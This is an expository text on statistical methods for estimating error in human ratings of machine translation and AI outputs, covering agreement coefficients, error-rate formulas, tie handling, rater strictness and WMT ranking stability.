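Omissions seem to be more common than false alarms. When the Google translators reviewed their own marks, they added between three and four for each one they deleted. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they added about two and a half. Atasoy and colleagues corrected about two and a half omissions per false alarm in SummEval and a little under three in QAGS-C. These ratios are probably close by coincidence, since the texts and methods were so different, but omissions outnumbered false alarms in every case. The imbalance was much greater in the medical answers.

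Raters miss errors more often than they raise false alarms because they have to notice each error among hundreds of correct words, while a false alarm requires them to actively misjudge correct text. The errors they missed also often took some inference to spot, such as the person wrongly described as a teammate or the husband's insult.

Some of the imbalance comes from the researchers' method. A language model that lists possible errors can reveal errors that raters missed, but not correct text that they marked as wrong, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 marks one by one and judged only 45.3% correct, although the crowd workers who made them had passed a qualification test. Professionals appear to do much better, but the Google translators still deleted a tenth of their own marks and more than a fifth of their colleagues'.

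Each of these figures compares a rating with a later rating that has errors of its own, so none is an absolute error rate. StorySumm found more errors with each new method, and a fourth method might have found more.

One could try to estimate the errors that nobody found, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see how many of the fish in a second catch have marks. With raters, suppose that A marks $n_A$ errors, B marks $n_B$, and $m$ of the errors are the same. If all the marks are correct, and A is no more likely to find an error because B found it, then A's recall is about $m/n_B$ and the total number of errors is about

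$$N \approx \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}.$$

In the English–Russian data, the evaluators marked 3.34 errors per segment and covered 52% of the professionals' marks. If they found the same share of all errors, the total is 3.34 / 0.52, or about 6.4 errors per segment. The professionals marked 4.66 errors per segment and covered 65% of the evaluators' marks, so the same calculation gives a total of about 7.2. By these estimates, the professionals would have found roughly two thirds of the errors.

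Both assumptions are doubtful, and their failures bias the total in opposite directions. Some errors, like *Schmalz*, are easier for every rater to spot than others, so raters overlap more than they would by chance, and the formula gives too low a total. Raters rarely coincide in their false alarms and matters of taste, which reduces the overlap and makes the total too high. We can't tell which effect is larger without knowing how many of the marks are false, and we would need the correct marks to know that.

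Researchers can measure how many errors raters miss by planting errors in a text, because they then know what is there. In the attention check by Kocmi and colleagues, MQM-trained raters missed 24% of the planted random words. That is a true omission rate, but random words hardly resemble the mistakes of a good translation system. A more useful test would be to plant wrong dates, missing negations and slightly wrong terms in translations that several professionals had already checked. But this would give a separate rate for each kind of error, and we could combine them only if we knew how often each kind occurs in real translations.

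## What agreement scores reveal about rating error, and what they hide

Reviewing finished ratings or planting errors in texts takes a lot of work, so researchers usually report how well the raters agree to show that their ratings are good. Two raters can give the same wrong answer, so an agreement score doesn't measure correctness, but readers easily assume it does. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) mention a manual for labelling conversations that describes kappa as a way to assess "labelling accuracy". With some assumptions, however, an agreement score can be used to estimate how often raters are wrong.

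### How to calculate agreement

Suppose two translators each decide whether 100 translations contain a major error.

| | Rater 2: major error | Rater 2: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: major error | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Rater 1: none | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of translations on which they give the same answer, here 80%. Some of that is luck. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would still report an error in 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of translations and no error in 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75%, so they would agree 57.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

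$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c} = \frac{0.80 - 0.575}{1 - 0.575} \approx 0.53$$

Here $A$ is raw agreement and $A_c$ is chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, regardless of text. For the table, alpha is also about 0.53. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that alpha has the advantage of handling several raters, missing ratings and degrees of disagreement. For scores from 0 to 100, researchers often measure disagreement by the squared difference, so 60 against 61 counts as 1 and 60 against 90 counts as 900.

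The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the texts:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance among ratings of the same text. Wei and Jia's figures for WMT's 2019 ratings (371 out of a total variance of 830) give an ICC of about 0.45. There are several versions of the ICC. Some count it as disagreement when one rater is always harsher than another, and some ignore it, so a paper needs to name the version it used.

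Pearson correlation ignores a constant difference in harshness between raters. If one rater scores five translations 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and another gives each of them 20 points less, their correlation is 1, but Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.40. A company that returns every translation scoring below 50 to the translator would return two using the harsher rater's scores and none using the milder rater's.

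Constant harshness matters less when the aim is to compare systems. Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020), in *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, had nine trained annotators score sentences from 0 to 100, and found that they spread their scores over the scale in quite different ways. Each annotator judged every system equally often, so a harsh annotator lowered every system's scores alike. The researchers adjusted for harshness only when picking out the worst sentences. Correlation was a reasonable measure of agreement here, but it varied a great deal between pairs of annotators. For fluency, the rank correlation was 0.83 for one pair and 0.16 for another, so a study with only two raters could have reported either figure.

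### From agreement to an error rate

Take a choice between two answers, one of which is right, and two raters who each choose the wrong one with probability $e$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Multiplying out gives $A = 1 - 2e + 2e^2$, and therefore

$$2A - 1 = (1 - 2e)^2, \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

At 80% agreement, $e$ is about 0.11, so each rater is wrong on roughly one text in nine. That is enough to make a true win rate of 60% look like 58%. An error rate of 0.89 would produce the same agreement, so choosing 0.11 also requires assuming that raters do better than chance. If the assumptions hold, both raters are wrong on only about 1% of the texts, so an answer they agree on is very likely to be right.

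Kappa equals $2A - 1$ only when the two answers are equally common, because chance agreement is then one half. In the table above, kappa is 0.53 and $2A - 1$ is 0.60. Estimating $e$ this way therefore requires raw agreement rather than kappa.

### Experts who judged AI systems' answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers from language models, includes a large set of physicians' judgements about whether a model's reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians. Two physicians therefore agreed about 77.5% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of about 13%.

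Since 77% of the judgements were "met", two physicians would often agree by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.36, compared with 0.55 for $2A - 1$, which assumes 50% chance agreement.

An error rate of 13% would make "not met" judgements much less reliable than "met" judgements. If the physicians were equally likely to misjudge good and bad replies, about 86% of the replies would really have met the criterion. Because good replies would be so common, misjudged ones would account for nearly half of all "not met" judgements.

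The errors may also be mostly in one direction. Suppose the physicians never failed a good reply but sometimes passed a bad one, much as raters who mark errors tend to miss real errors more often than they mark false ones. To produce the same 22.5% and 77%, they would have to pass about half of the bad replies, and 22% of all their judgements would be wrong. The agreement figures fit this account and the one with 13% of judgements wrong equally well.

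In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare models' work with a human expert's on tasks such as preparing slides and spreadsheets. A comparison took over an hour on average. The paper reports 70.8% agreement between experts, which would mean an error rate of about 18%.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored an expert's verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts' scores, so a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as half an agreement. A score of 70.8% could mean that 70.8% of pairs matched and the rest were opposite, or that only 41.6% matched and the rest each paired a tie with a win or a loss.

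To use the two-answer formula, we would have to make the experts break their ties, for example by tossing a coin. A tie against a win would still count as half an agreement on average. But two experts who had both declared a tie would now agree only half the time, whereas GDPval counts them as fully agreeing. If both experts declared a tie in 10% of cases, agreement would drop to about 66% and the estimated error rate would rise to 22%. So 18% is probably too low, but we can't tell by how much because GDPval doesn't report how often both experts declared a tie.

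Ties also raise the agreement experts would reach by guessing. If a third of the verdicts were ties and the rest were evenly divided, two people guessing would score about 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha are less suitable for their data because the three verdicts have an order. But alpha can account for that order by counting a tie against a win as half a disagreement. An alpha would have made the 70.8% easier to interpret.

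GDPval's experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a person's. They were no less skilled when they judged the stronger models, so an error rate from this formula depends on both the raters and the texts. It will tend to rise as systems produce work more like each other's or a person's.

### Raters who are wrong together

The assumption most likely to fail badly is that raters make errors independently. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to witnesses, who can share a prejudice and give the same false account.

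Suppose that one translation in ten is fluent but wrong and both raters miss the error, and that each rater independently misjudges 5% of the rest. They agree on about 91% of the translations, which gives an error rate of 4.5% under the formula, but each rater is actually wrong 14.5% of the time. If both raters missed the error in more translations, their agreement would rise and their estimated error rate would fall, even though they would be wrong more often.

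This is a realistic worry: STORYSUMM's first annotators had a kappa of 0.85 but missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries.

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure agreement and correctness separately. For *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored 102 pairs of database entries for how likely they were to describe the same thing. Their average score was right for all 50 matching pairs but for only 43 of the 52 non-matching pairs, so all nine errors were non-matching pairs scored as matches. An agreement score alone would not have revealed this bias. The task also had clear answers, which most questions about generated text don't.

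GDPval may contain a shared error too. The professionals didn't officially know which work came from a model, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that habits of style could have given it away. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If most professionals distrust work they recognise as a machine's, they will agree more often for a reason that has nothing to do with quality. (The same would be true if they were too easily impressed by it.)

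*AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that errors that annotators share also weaken every test that uses human ratings as the reference, because a language model that repeats the annotators' mistakes agrees with their ratings.

### Rare errors and low kappas

Most translations by a good system contain no major error, and this alone can produce a low kappa. Consider two raters who each misjudge 5% of good texts and 5% of bad texts, independently of each other. Their raw agreement is 90.5% regardless of how many texts are bad. If half the texts are bad, their kappa is 0.81. If 5% are bad, it is 0.45, and if 1% are bad, it is 0.14. Many researchers still use a set of labels that would class the same two raters' agreement as "almost perfect", "moderate" or "slight" in these three cases.

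Some researchers therefore report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which is $2A - 1$ when there are two possible answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports it because nearly all the labels in its data were "correct". The three experts who annotated the AI output agreed 92.6% of the time, which gives an adjusted kappa of about 0.85.

The adjustment is fair if the question is how often raters are wrong, but it can make them look better at finding bad texts than they are. When 5% of texts are bad and raters misjudge 5% of all texts, half of the texts they call bad are fine. The kappa of 0.45 reflects this problem better than the adjusted figure of 0.81. The most informative extra number is how often one rater reports an error in a text when the other has reported one, which is 50% in this example.

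### Unequal raters and uneven texts

If one rater is wrong with probability $e_1$ and the other with probability $e_2$, the formula becomes

$$2A - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2).$$

Agreement of 80% can then mean that each rater is wrong 11% of the time, or that one is never wrong and the other is wrong 20% of the time. Two ratings of each text aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart, and the difference would matter a good deal to a researcher who has to decide whose ratings to keep.

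Adding a third rater makes it possible to estimate each rater's error rate. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of texts, raters 1 and 3 on 77%, and raters 2 and 3 on 74%. These scores give three equations for the three unknown error rates, and the solution is 5%, 10% and 20%. The method still requires that raters make mistakes independently, that there are only two possible answers, and that each rater is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort* (Rzhetsky, Shatkay and Wilbur, 2009) builds fuller models on a similar idea and uses them to give each annotation a probability of being correct.

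In HealthBench, a few harsh physicians do not seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the judgements. Leaving out the votes of seven physicians with unusual records changed the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. These checks detect harshness better than carelessness, because a careless physician whose mistakes go equally in both directions can have a normal pass rate.

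The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise, such as differences in how physicians react to the same case or how one physician judges it from day to day. That seems too high, because their model has no term for the quality of the individual reply, so the remainder must include real differences between replies that both physicians noticed. The kappa of 0.36 suggests that two physicians share roughly 36% of the variance, which leaves about 64% for disagreement.

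Texts vary in how hard they are to rate, just as raters vary. Nearly everyone would spot the error in a text that calls lard a vegetable, but translators may disagree about a slightly odd preposition. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) models an extreme case, in which all raters agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider two raters who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both answers equally common, so that kappa is 0.80. They assume that raters agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones, so the 100 disagreements must all be on hard items. Random guesses match half the time, so the raters should have agreed by luck on about another 100 hard items. That is about 11% of the 900 agreements, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that a cautious researcher should allow for up to 13.8%.

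The earlier formula assumes that all items are equally easy to misjudge. Under that assumption, 90% agreement means that each rater is wrong 5% of the time and that only 0.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. If raters instead make mistakes only on hard items, where they guess and are right half the time, each rater is wrong 10% of the time and nearly 6% of the agreed answers are wrong. For 80% agreement, the same two assumptions give rater error rates of 11% and 20%. Real texts probably lie between these two cases, so it would be better to report a range than a single estimate. Even the range is too low if some texts mislead most raters.

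More raters can produce cleaner data even when kappa is lower. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman imagine five raters who all agree on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is about 0.64, which many researchers would reject. But five raters flipping coins would all agree only one time in sixteen, so, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the unanimous answers are due to chance. Two raters would need a kappa of 0.93 for their agreed answers to be as clean.

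One recommendation is to test programs only on items that raters agree on, and to publish an estimate of the remaining noise. In an example with 900 agreed answers, luck on the hard items could put one program up to 35 answers ahead of an equally good one. But a program can then do well without being tested on difficult texts, which are often the ones that distinguish current systems.

### Disagreement that isn't error

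The formula treats every disagreement as someone's mistake. If both answers are defensible, the estimate of $e$ is too high.

HealthBench illustrates this because physicians had separately labelled many of its prompts, as a group, for uncertainty. When a prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant information, the physicians judging the replies were split in 28.0% of cases. When nothing was uncertain, they were split in 13.2%. Under the formula, these figures would mean that physicians are wrong 17% of the time on the uncertain prompts and 7% of the time on the others.

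The physicians probably disagreed more because they filled in missing details differently, not because they became so much more careless. If a user asks about a headache without mentioning age or other symptoms, one physician may think of a healthy student and another of an elderly patient on blood thinners. They can then rate the same reply differently and both be correct for the patient they have in mind.

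Uncertainty about the medicine itself had no measurable effect on how often physicians disagreed. They were split in 13.4% of cases where this was the only uncertainty, almost the same as where there was none. Perhaps they agreed that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. This is encouraging for evaluation designers, because missing information is easier to supply than missing medical knowledge. However, the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better prompts.

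### Why no threshold is safe

Papers that judge agreement by a fixed threshold don't all use the same threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a kappa above 0.67 as acceptable for drawing conclusions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) cites 0.60 as a standard for strong agreement. A kappa of 0.63 would meet the second threshold but not the first.

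Krippendorff's agreement limits of 0.67 and 0.8 come from a remark about a different kind of research. According to *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008), he observed that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended not to be significant when agreement was below 0.8, provided the disagreement was random. Language researchers who later adopted the number mostly forgot this condition.

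Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to show why the condition matters. They generated 3,000 examples in which a simple feature helped to predict one of five labels. They then changed some labels to imitate human mistakes, making 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 examples with these mistakes and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the labels with mistakes (the only ones a real researcher would have) and once against the true labels.

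When the mistakes were random, the network did better against the true labels than against the faulty ones, because the mistakes had no pattern for it to learn. Even data with a low kappa could therefore be useful. In another version, the simulated annotators used the rarest label too often. The network learned to overuse it too, and was scored as correct whenever it matched an annotator's mistake. This inflated its measured performance at kappas that researchers normally accept, and could do so even above 0.8 if the feature only weakly predicted the label. An automatic metric can look more accurate than it is for the same reason, if developers train and test it on ratings by translators who share a rating habit.

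Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. Their test takes only the items on which two people disagree and checks whether one person's label helps to predict the other's. If it does, the disagreements aren't random. The test needs at least three possible answers, because with only two, one person's label in a disagreement always determines the other's. In that case, it makes more sense to check which rater gave which answer. In the table at the start, rater 2 alone reported an error 15 times and rater 1 alone did so 5 times. Random mistakes by equally strict raters would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time, so rater 2 is probably stricter. Neither check would detect a habit that both raters share, because such a habit causes no disagreement.

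### Low agreement on texts, high agreement on systems

Raters who disagree about nearly every sentence can still agree on which system is best. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports agreement at three levels for the same ratings. Three annotators marked the errors in 240 short texts that four systems had generated from data such as weather forecasts, hockey results and phone specifications.

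| What the annotators had to agree on | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which words are wrong, and in what way | 0.37 |
| How many errors a text contains | 0.58 |
| How many errors a system makes on average | 0.90 |

Part of the improvement comes from ignoring trivial differences. If one annotator marks "5000 mAh" in a phone description and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", they have marked different words but counted the same number of errors.

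The rest comes mostly from averaging. Suppose the true average scores of several systems have a variance of 1, while the noise in one person's rating of one text has a variance of 25. Two people who each rated one text per system would hardly agree about the systems, with an ICC of about 0.04. If each averaged their ratings over 100 texts per system, the noise variance would fall to 0.25 and the ICC would rise to 0.80, even though their ratings of individual texts would be just as noisy.

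Agreement about systems also depends on how different the systems are. On the hockey summaries, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent's annotators found an average of 4.47 errors per text for one system and 0.22 for another. Even careless raters could put those two in the right order. With only four systems, an alpha of 0.90 doesn't show that the annotators would also agree about two systems of nearly equal quality.

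Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, deliberately chose pairs of closely matched systems. Professional translators used three methods to judge which of two translations was better, two of which showed the translations side by side. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.22 and 0.36, but the researchers still describe the system rankings as stable across the three methods. Since the same translators used all three, this stability is good evidence against random noise in the rankings, but we can learn little from it about habits the translators share.

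Averaging ratings can even increase the agreement that comes from shared preferences. If three people all slightly prefer one system's style, noise may hide this in their ratings of single texts, but it will show clearly in each system's average. The three annotators in the data-to-text study were researchers on the project, and their proposed method came first. They may well have judged it fairly, but if all three had been a little generous to it, their agreement about the systems would have increased.

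Averaging didn't improve agreement on every kind of error. For statements that were misleading but not false, alpha was close to zero for single texts and slightly negative for systems. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent conclude that such errors are subjective. They may also be too rare to compare. In the same 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 284 incorrect facts but only 35 misleading passages. In either case, the overall alpha of 0.90 doesn't support a claim that one system is less misleading than another.

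A similar effect can make an automatic judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people scored each of 198 answers, and a language model's scores agreed better with their average than the people agreed with one another. The paper gives averaging as a likely reason. If single raters correlate at 0.40 with each other, a program exactly as noisy as one of them would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of three, because the average is less noisy than one person's scores. A fair comparison would measure the program and a fourth person against the same average.

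### What an evaluation should report

The most useful data to publish are all the individual ratings, as Plank asks, with an anonymous label for each rater. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, see whether one rater was much harsher than the rest, and check which way the disagreements lean. If privacy rules this out, a table of counts like the one at the start of this section is a good substitute when there are two raters and a few possible answers. Kappa alone is not a good substitute because many different tables give the same kappa.

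For each question raters answered, a paper should report raw agreement together with kappa or alpha, how common each answer was, and how it counted ties. It should also report agreement at the level its conclusion is about. A paper that ranks systems needs to report agreement about systems, along with the number of systems and the differences between their scores. A paper that uses single ratings to train a metric needs to report agreement about single texts.

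Researchers should also report how well raters agree with themselves, which *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes they rarely do. Song, Riley and colleagues measured something similar without asking anyone to repeat a rating. Different systems sometimes make the same mistake when translating the same sentence, and a consistent rater should mark it in both translations. When translators saw one translation at a time, their consistency on such mistakes was only 27% for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Some of these inconsistencies may only be differences in which words they highlighted, but taste can't easily explain why the same translator would mark a mistake in one translation and leave it in the next.

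A paper that turns agreement into an error rate should give a range and state its assumptions. For two raters who agree 80% of the time, it could report an error rate "between 11% and 20%, if they don't share mistakes." Planted errors can help show whether raters share mistakes, but a small set gives only a rough estimate. If raters miss 20 of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors of that kind could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

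## Whether rating errors cancel out when two systems are compared

A researcher who only wants to know which of two systems is better can tolerate some wrong ratings. If raters are equally careless with both systems and their mistakes favour neither, the mistakes should roughly cancel out and the better system should still score higher, although its lead will look smaller than it is. Mistakes that favour one system can make the worse system score higher.

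### Random errors shrink the lead

Suppose raters see outputs from systems A and B for many inputs and must choose one each time. A's output is better for a share $p$ of the inputs, and raters choose wrongly with probability $e$, whichever system did better. They choose A correctly when A's output is better and by mistake when B's is, so A's observed win rate is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

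Subtracting one half from each side gives A's lead over an even result:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Rating errors multiply the better system's lead by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate. At $e = 0.11$, the rate estimated from 80% agreement, the factor is 0.78, so a true win rate of 60% appears as about 58%.

A stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half, but errors shrink its lead, and a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. With perfect raters, a researcher needs about 194 inputs to have an 80% chance of finding that a true win rate of 60% is significantly above 50%. With an error rate of 0.11, the researcher needs about 320. At that error rate, 194 inputs give only a 59% chance of finding the difference, and the researcher may conclude that the systems are equally good.

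Shrinkage also makes it hard to compare win rates from different studies. A 60% win rate from perfect raters and a 56% win rate from raters who are wrong a fifth of the time could come from the same two systems.

### Unequal error rates

The formula assumes that raters recognise A's better outputs as reliably as B's. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, drop that assumption. They wrote their formula for language models that act as judges, but it applies equally well to people. If raters choose correctly with probability $a$ when A's output is better and with probability $b$ when B's is, then

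$$q = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p).$$

Suppose system A's output is truly better than system B's on 45% of inputs, and raters recognise the better output 95% of the time when it is A's but only 80% of the time when it is B's. A's observed win rate is then 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.55, or about 54%, so the worse system appears to win. Adding more inputs only makes the wrong result look more certain. The raters are wrong on about 13% of inputs. If they had made errors at that rate regardless of which system's output was better, A's observed win rate would have been about 46%, and B would correctly have come out ahead.

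Rating errors can reverse a comparison even when raters aren't prejudiced towards either system. Suppose A is slightly better on 60% of sentences and B is far better on the other 40%. Raters choose correctly 70% of the time when the difference is slight and 98% of the time when it is large. A's observed win rate is then 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40, or 43%. This may do little harm, since B probably has the better average, but it wrongly suggests that B wins more often.

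Missed errors can have the same effect if raters miss a larger share of one system's errors than of the other's. Suppose one system makes 3 grammar mistakes per segment and another makes 4 subtle mistakes of meaning in fluent text. If raters find 90% of the grammar mistakes and half of the subtle ones, they count 2.7 errors for the first system and 2.0 for the second. This is plausible because annotators tend to miss errors that take some inference to spot. When Popov and colleagues had better-qualified people rate WMT's Russian translations again, the ranking changed somewhat, so the original raters had probably missed a larger share of some systems' errors than of others'.

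### What happens to ties

Many evaluations let raters say that two outputs are equally good. Raters can then make six kinds of mistake, because they can record each of the three true outcomes as either of the other two. Deriu and colleagues arrange the probabilities of each recorded outcome, given the true one, in a three-by-three table they call a mixture matrix. They use it for automatic metrics, but the same mathematics can be applied to human raters.

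Take two systems where A truly wins 30% of comparisons, ties 45% and loses 25%. When A truly wins, raters record a win 80% of the time, a tie 15% and a loss 5%, and for true losses the figures are the mirror image. They recognise 80% of true ties and split the rest evenly between the systems. Multiplying the matrix by the true rates gives the observed ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.10 & 0.05 \\ 0.15 & 0.80 & 0.15 \\ 0.05 & 0.10 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.45 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2975 \\ 0.4425 \\ 0.2600 \end{pmatrix}$$

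Each column shows how raters record one true outcome, in the order win, tie, loss. A's lead (wins minus losses) falls from 0.05 to 0.0375, the same shrinkage as before.

Now suppose the raters still recognise 80% of true ties but record 5% of them as wins for A and 15% as wins for B. A's observed win rate falls to 0.275 and its loss rate rises to 0.2825. A's lead becomes −0.0075, so B appears to be ahead, even though the raters are as accurate as before, with 80% of their answers right for every outcome.

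The general expression for this example shows how little it takes:

$$\text{observed lead} = 0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times (l_A - l_B)$$

Here $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the shares of true ties that raters give to A and to B. B overtakes A once $l_B$ exceeds $l_A$ by more than about 8 percentage points. In a true tie the outputs don't differ in quality, so a slight preference for longer or more familiar-sounding text can easily decide the rating. True ties are also likely to be more common when the two systems are closer in quality.

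von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a measure of how far mistakes lean towards one system. They take the change in A's lead, counted in comparisons, and divide it by the number of mistakes:

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{observed lead} - \text{true lead}}{\text{number of mistakes}}$$

Recording a loss as a win changes the lead by 2, and recording a tie as a win changes it by 1, so the score, which is the average change per mistake, ranges from −2 to 2. In one example, A and B each win 100 of 300 comparisons and tie the rest. If ten of B's wins are recorded as A's, A leads by 20 and the score is 2. If ten of A's wins are also recorded as B's, there are twenty mistakes, but the lead and the score are both zero.

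The researchers apply the score to metrics and treat human ratings as the truth, but they note that it could also compare two sets of human ratings, such as a crowd's and those of professionals. However, random errors tend to shrink the better system's lead, and the score counts this as favouritism. If A truly wins 60 of 100 comparisons and raters misjudge 11% at random, about 6.6 mistakes hurt A and 4.4 help it. The score is then −0.4, even though the raters favour neither system.

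How often a judge declares ties also affects the size of a lead. In WMT's 2022 data, human raters scored the system Online-W above JDExploreAcademy in 24.1% of comparisons and below it in 18.6%, a lead of 5.5 points. With the metric COMET-22, which almost never produces a tie, Online-W scored higher in 57.5% and lower in 42.2%, a lead of 15.3 points. Most of this increase, which Von Däniken and colleagues present as an example of favouritism, comes from breaking ties, since Online-W won 56% of the untied comparisons with human ratings and 58% with the metric. People who dislike declaring ties would inflate a lead in the same way.

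### Lenient raters and uneven workloads

A lenient rater doesn't distort a comparison if both systems benefit equally. But Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that a lenient rater may happen to get most of one system's outputs and raise that system's score.

In one study, two professional translators who regularly do MQM work could give the same translations quite different distributions of scores. After reading through the data, the researchers suspected that most such differences came from strictness, with one rater calling an error minor where another called it major.

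Even a small imbalance in how segments are assigned to raters can matter when systems are close. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the mildest Chinese–English rater averaged 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest averaged 6.27. Suppose this gap is due entirely to strictness, and these two raters split the segments of two equally good systems. If the mild rater gets 52% of one system's segments and 48% of the other's, the systems' scores will differ by 0.11 points, slightly more than the gap between the two best machine systems in that study.

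WMT long tried to remove strictness by rescaling. For each score $x$, it subtracted the rater's average and divided by the standard deviation of that rater's scores:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Rescaling each rater's scores works if all raters see a similar mix of translations. Otherwise, a high average could mean that the rater was generous or that the translations were good, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example with four translations. If a rater scores them 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes 0 after rescaling. If the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The same raw score therefore becomes a higher rescaled score when the rater's other translations are worse.

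This became a practical problem in 2019, when WMT began showing raters whole documents. A batch of about 100 segments then held only a few documents, each translated by one system, so many batches left out most of the systems. Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020 after removing a single system. If rescaling corrected only for strictness, the remaining systems would have kept their order. Removing the worst system changed their order in 4 of the 21 rankings based on isolated sentences and in 18 of the 25 based on sentences with document context. Removing the best system changed it in none of the 21 and in 17 of the 25.

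Many of these changes were swaps between systems that were already not significantly different. But in 10 of the 25 document rankings, the division into significantly different groups changed too. Knowles also simulated weaker competitors by dividing the human translations' scores by a fixed number. In the 2020 English–German ranking, the system AFRL was originally slightly above the system PROMT, but not significantly. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 put AFRL significantly above PROMT, and dividing them by 2 put it significantly below, even though the raw ratings of both systems stayed the same.

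The raters also saw a different sample of documents from each system. Knowles found that some documents were easy for nearly every system and others hard, so a system could score well because its sample contained more of the easy ones. Professionals need whole documents to notice some errors, but WMT introduced a new source of error by providing them. WMT had stopped using separate samples by 2023.

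Researchers can remove most of these problems by giving the same raters every system's translation of a document, as Song and colleagues did. But that doesn't help if a rater prefers a kind of text that one system produces more often.

### Confident answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some cases and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error.

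The tone might change the real number of errors, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone of the answer | Contained a factual error, according to crowd workers | Contained a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
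| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Anyone using these workers' ratings to compare a cautious system with an assertive one would have chosen the wrong one as more accurate.

The researchers' own figures are uncertain. The 300 answers covered five styles, about 60 each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But these problems don't explain as easily why the gap between their figures and the workers' grew from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. Part of that gap probably comes from combining the workers' ratings by majority vote, which usually discarded an error that only one of several workers noticed.

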